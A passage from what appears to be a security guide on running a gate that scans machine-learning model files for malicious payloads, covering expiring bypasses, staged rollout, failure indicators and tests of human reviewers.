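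When a bypass expires, the gate has to resume blocking automatically. A reminder or a ticket isn't enough, because it depends on the same busy person who forgot to restore the setting in the earlier example. The gate can store an end time with each bypass and ignore the bypass after that. As a second safeguard, a nightly job can overwrite the gate's settings with an approved copy, which would also undo an unofficial switch to warn-only mode. Anyone who wanted to keep the gate in that mode would then need someone else's agreement to change the approved copy.

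### Introducing the gate in stages

A new gate is most at risk of being switched off in its first weeks, when it scans all the models that the company already uses. Code scanners have the same problem, and there are two established ways to handle it. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), from a company that sells a code analyser, describes suppressing all existing warnings so that the tool reports only new ones. The team is supposed to return to the old warnings later. Google's compiler teams instead fixed every existing instance of a problem across the company's code before letting the check stop builds. In a survey of developers who had received these ready-made fixes, 57% were pleased and 2% responded negatively.

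Ignoring the existing stock is riskier with models, because a file that has been in use for months could already contain a payload. Fixing everything first may take too long. A company can combine the two approaches:

1. Run the gate in warn-only mode for a fixed period, such as four weeks, with an end date that everybody knows. Scan the stored models as well, and count the alarms and errors.
2. Review the most credible alarms at once, such as those for `exec` or `os.system`, and begin blocking them for old and new models alike.
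3. Offer teams a safetensors version of their flagged models where one exists. Give the remaining old files temporary exceptions, one for each hash, with the verdict "not yet reviewed".
4. Block all other findings in new files, and let the temporary exceptions run out in batches.

Without batches, 300 temporary exceptions would expire and need review on the same day. Spreading them over three months leaves reviewers with 100 a month, plus the new ones. The warn-only period in the first step needs to end automatically, for the same reason the emergency bypass does.

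### Signs that the gate is failing

A gate can go on running and filling its log long after it has stopped protecting anything. These measures help to reveal that:

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless test file that the scanner should flag, sent through the whole gate every day | It gets through, or no alert arrives | Warn-only mode or a broken scanner |
| Models in production whose hashes appear in the gate's log | Less than 100% | Teams load models by another route |
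| Expired exceptions still in use | Any | The gate doesn't enforce the dates |
| Exceptions that no longer match a finding | A growing number | Nobody removes old records |
| Exceptions wider than one file | A growing number | Reviewers silence rules to save time |
| Waiting time for a verdict | Longer each month | Too few reviewers |
| Emergency bypasses | More each month, or many from one team | The normal route is too slow |

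The test file in the first row gives the most direct evidence. Under a similar NIST requirement, SI-3(6), organisations introduce known harmless code and verify that the system detects and reports it. For a gate, the test should also confirm that the file was blocked, because a gate in warn-only mode would still detect and report it.

Exceptions that match nothing are worth removing because they can later hide new findings. In six of the 59 cases in the study by Hu and colleagues, suppressions that had hidden nothing for a while began to hide new warnings. An exception can also stop matching because the scanner's developers have renamed the finding. Pylint's developers once renamed a common type of warning, and 99 suppressions in the study still used the old name. If a model scanner's developers did the same, the gate would block every model with an exception for that finding. The company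 should therefore test each new scanner version against its existing exceptions before putting it into use.

The share of requests that reviewers approve is a poor measure of how carefully they review, because almost all alarms are false and even careful reviewers will approve nearly everything. At the hub-wide estimate of one real alarm in 550, a team that handles 40 alarms a month would see a malicious model about once every 14 months, and few people stay alert for something that rare. The company can test its reviewers by occasionally slipping a model into the queue with a forbidden import, a plausible excuse and a payload that does nothing, and seeing whether they stop it.
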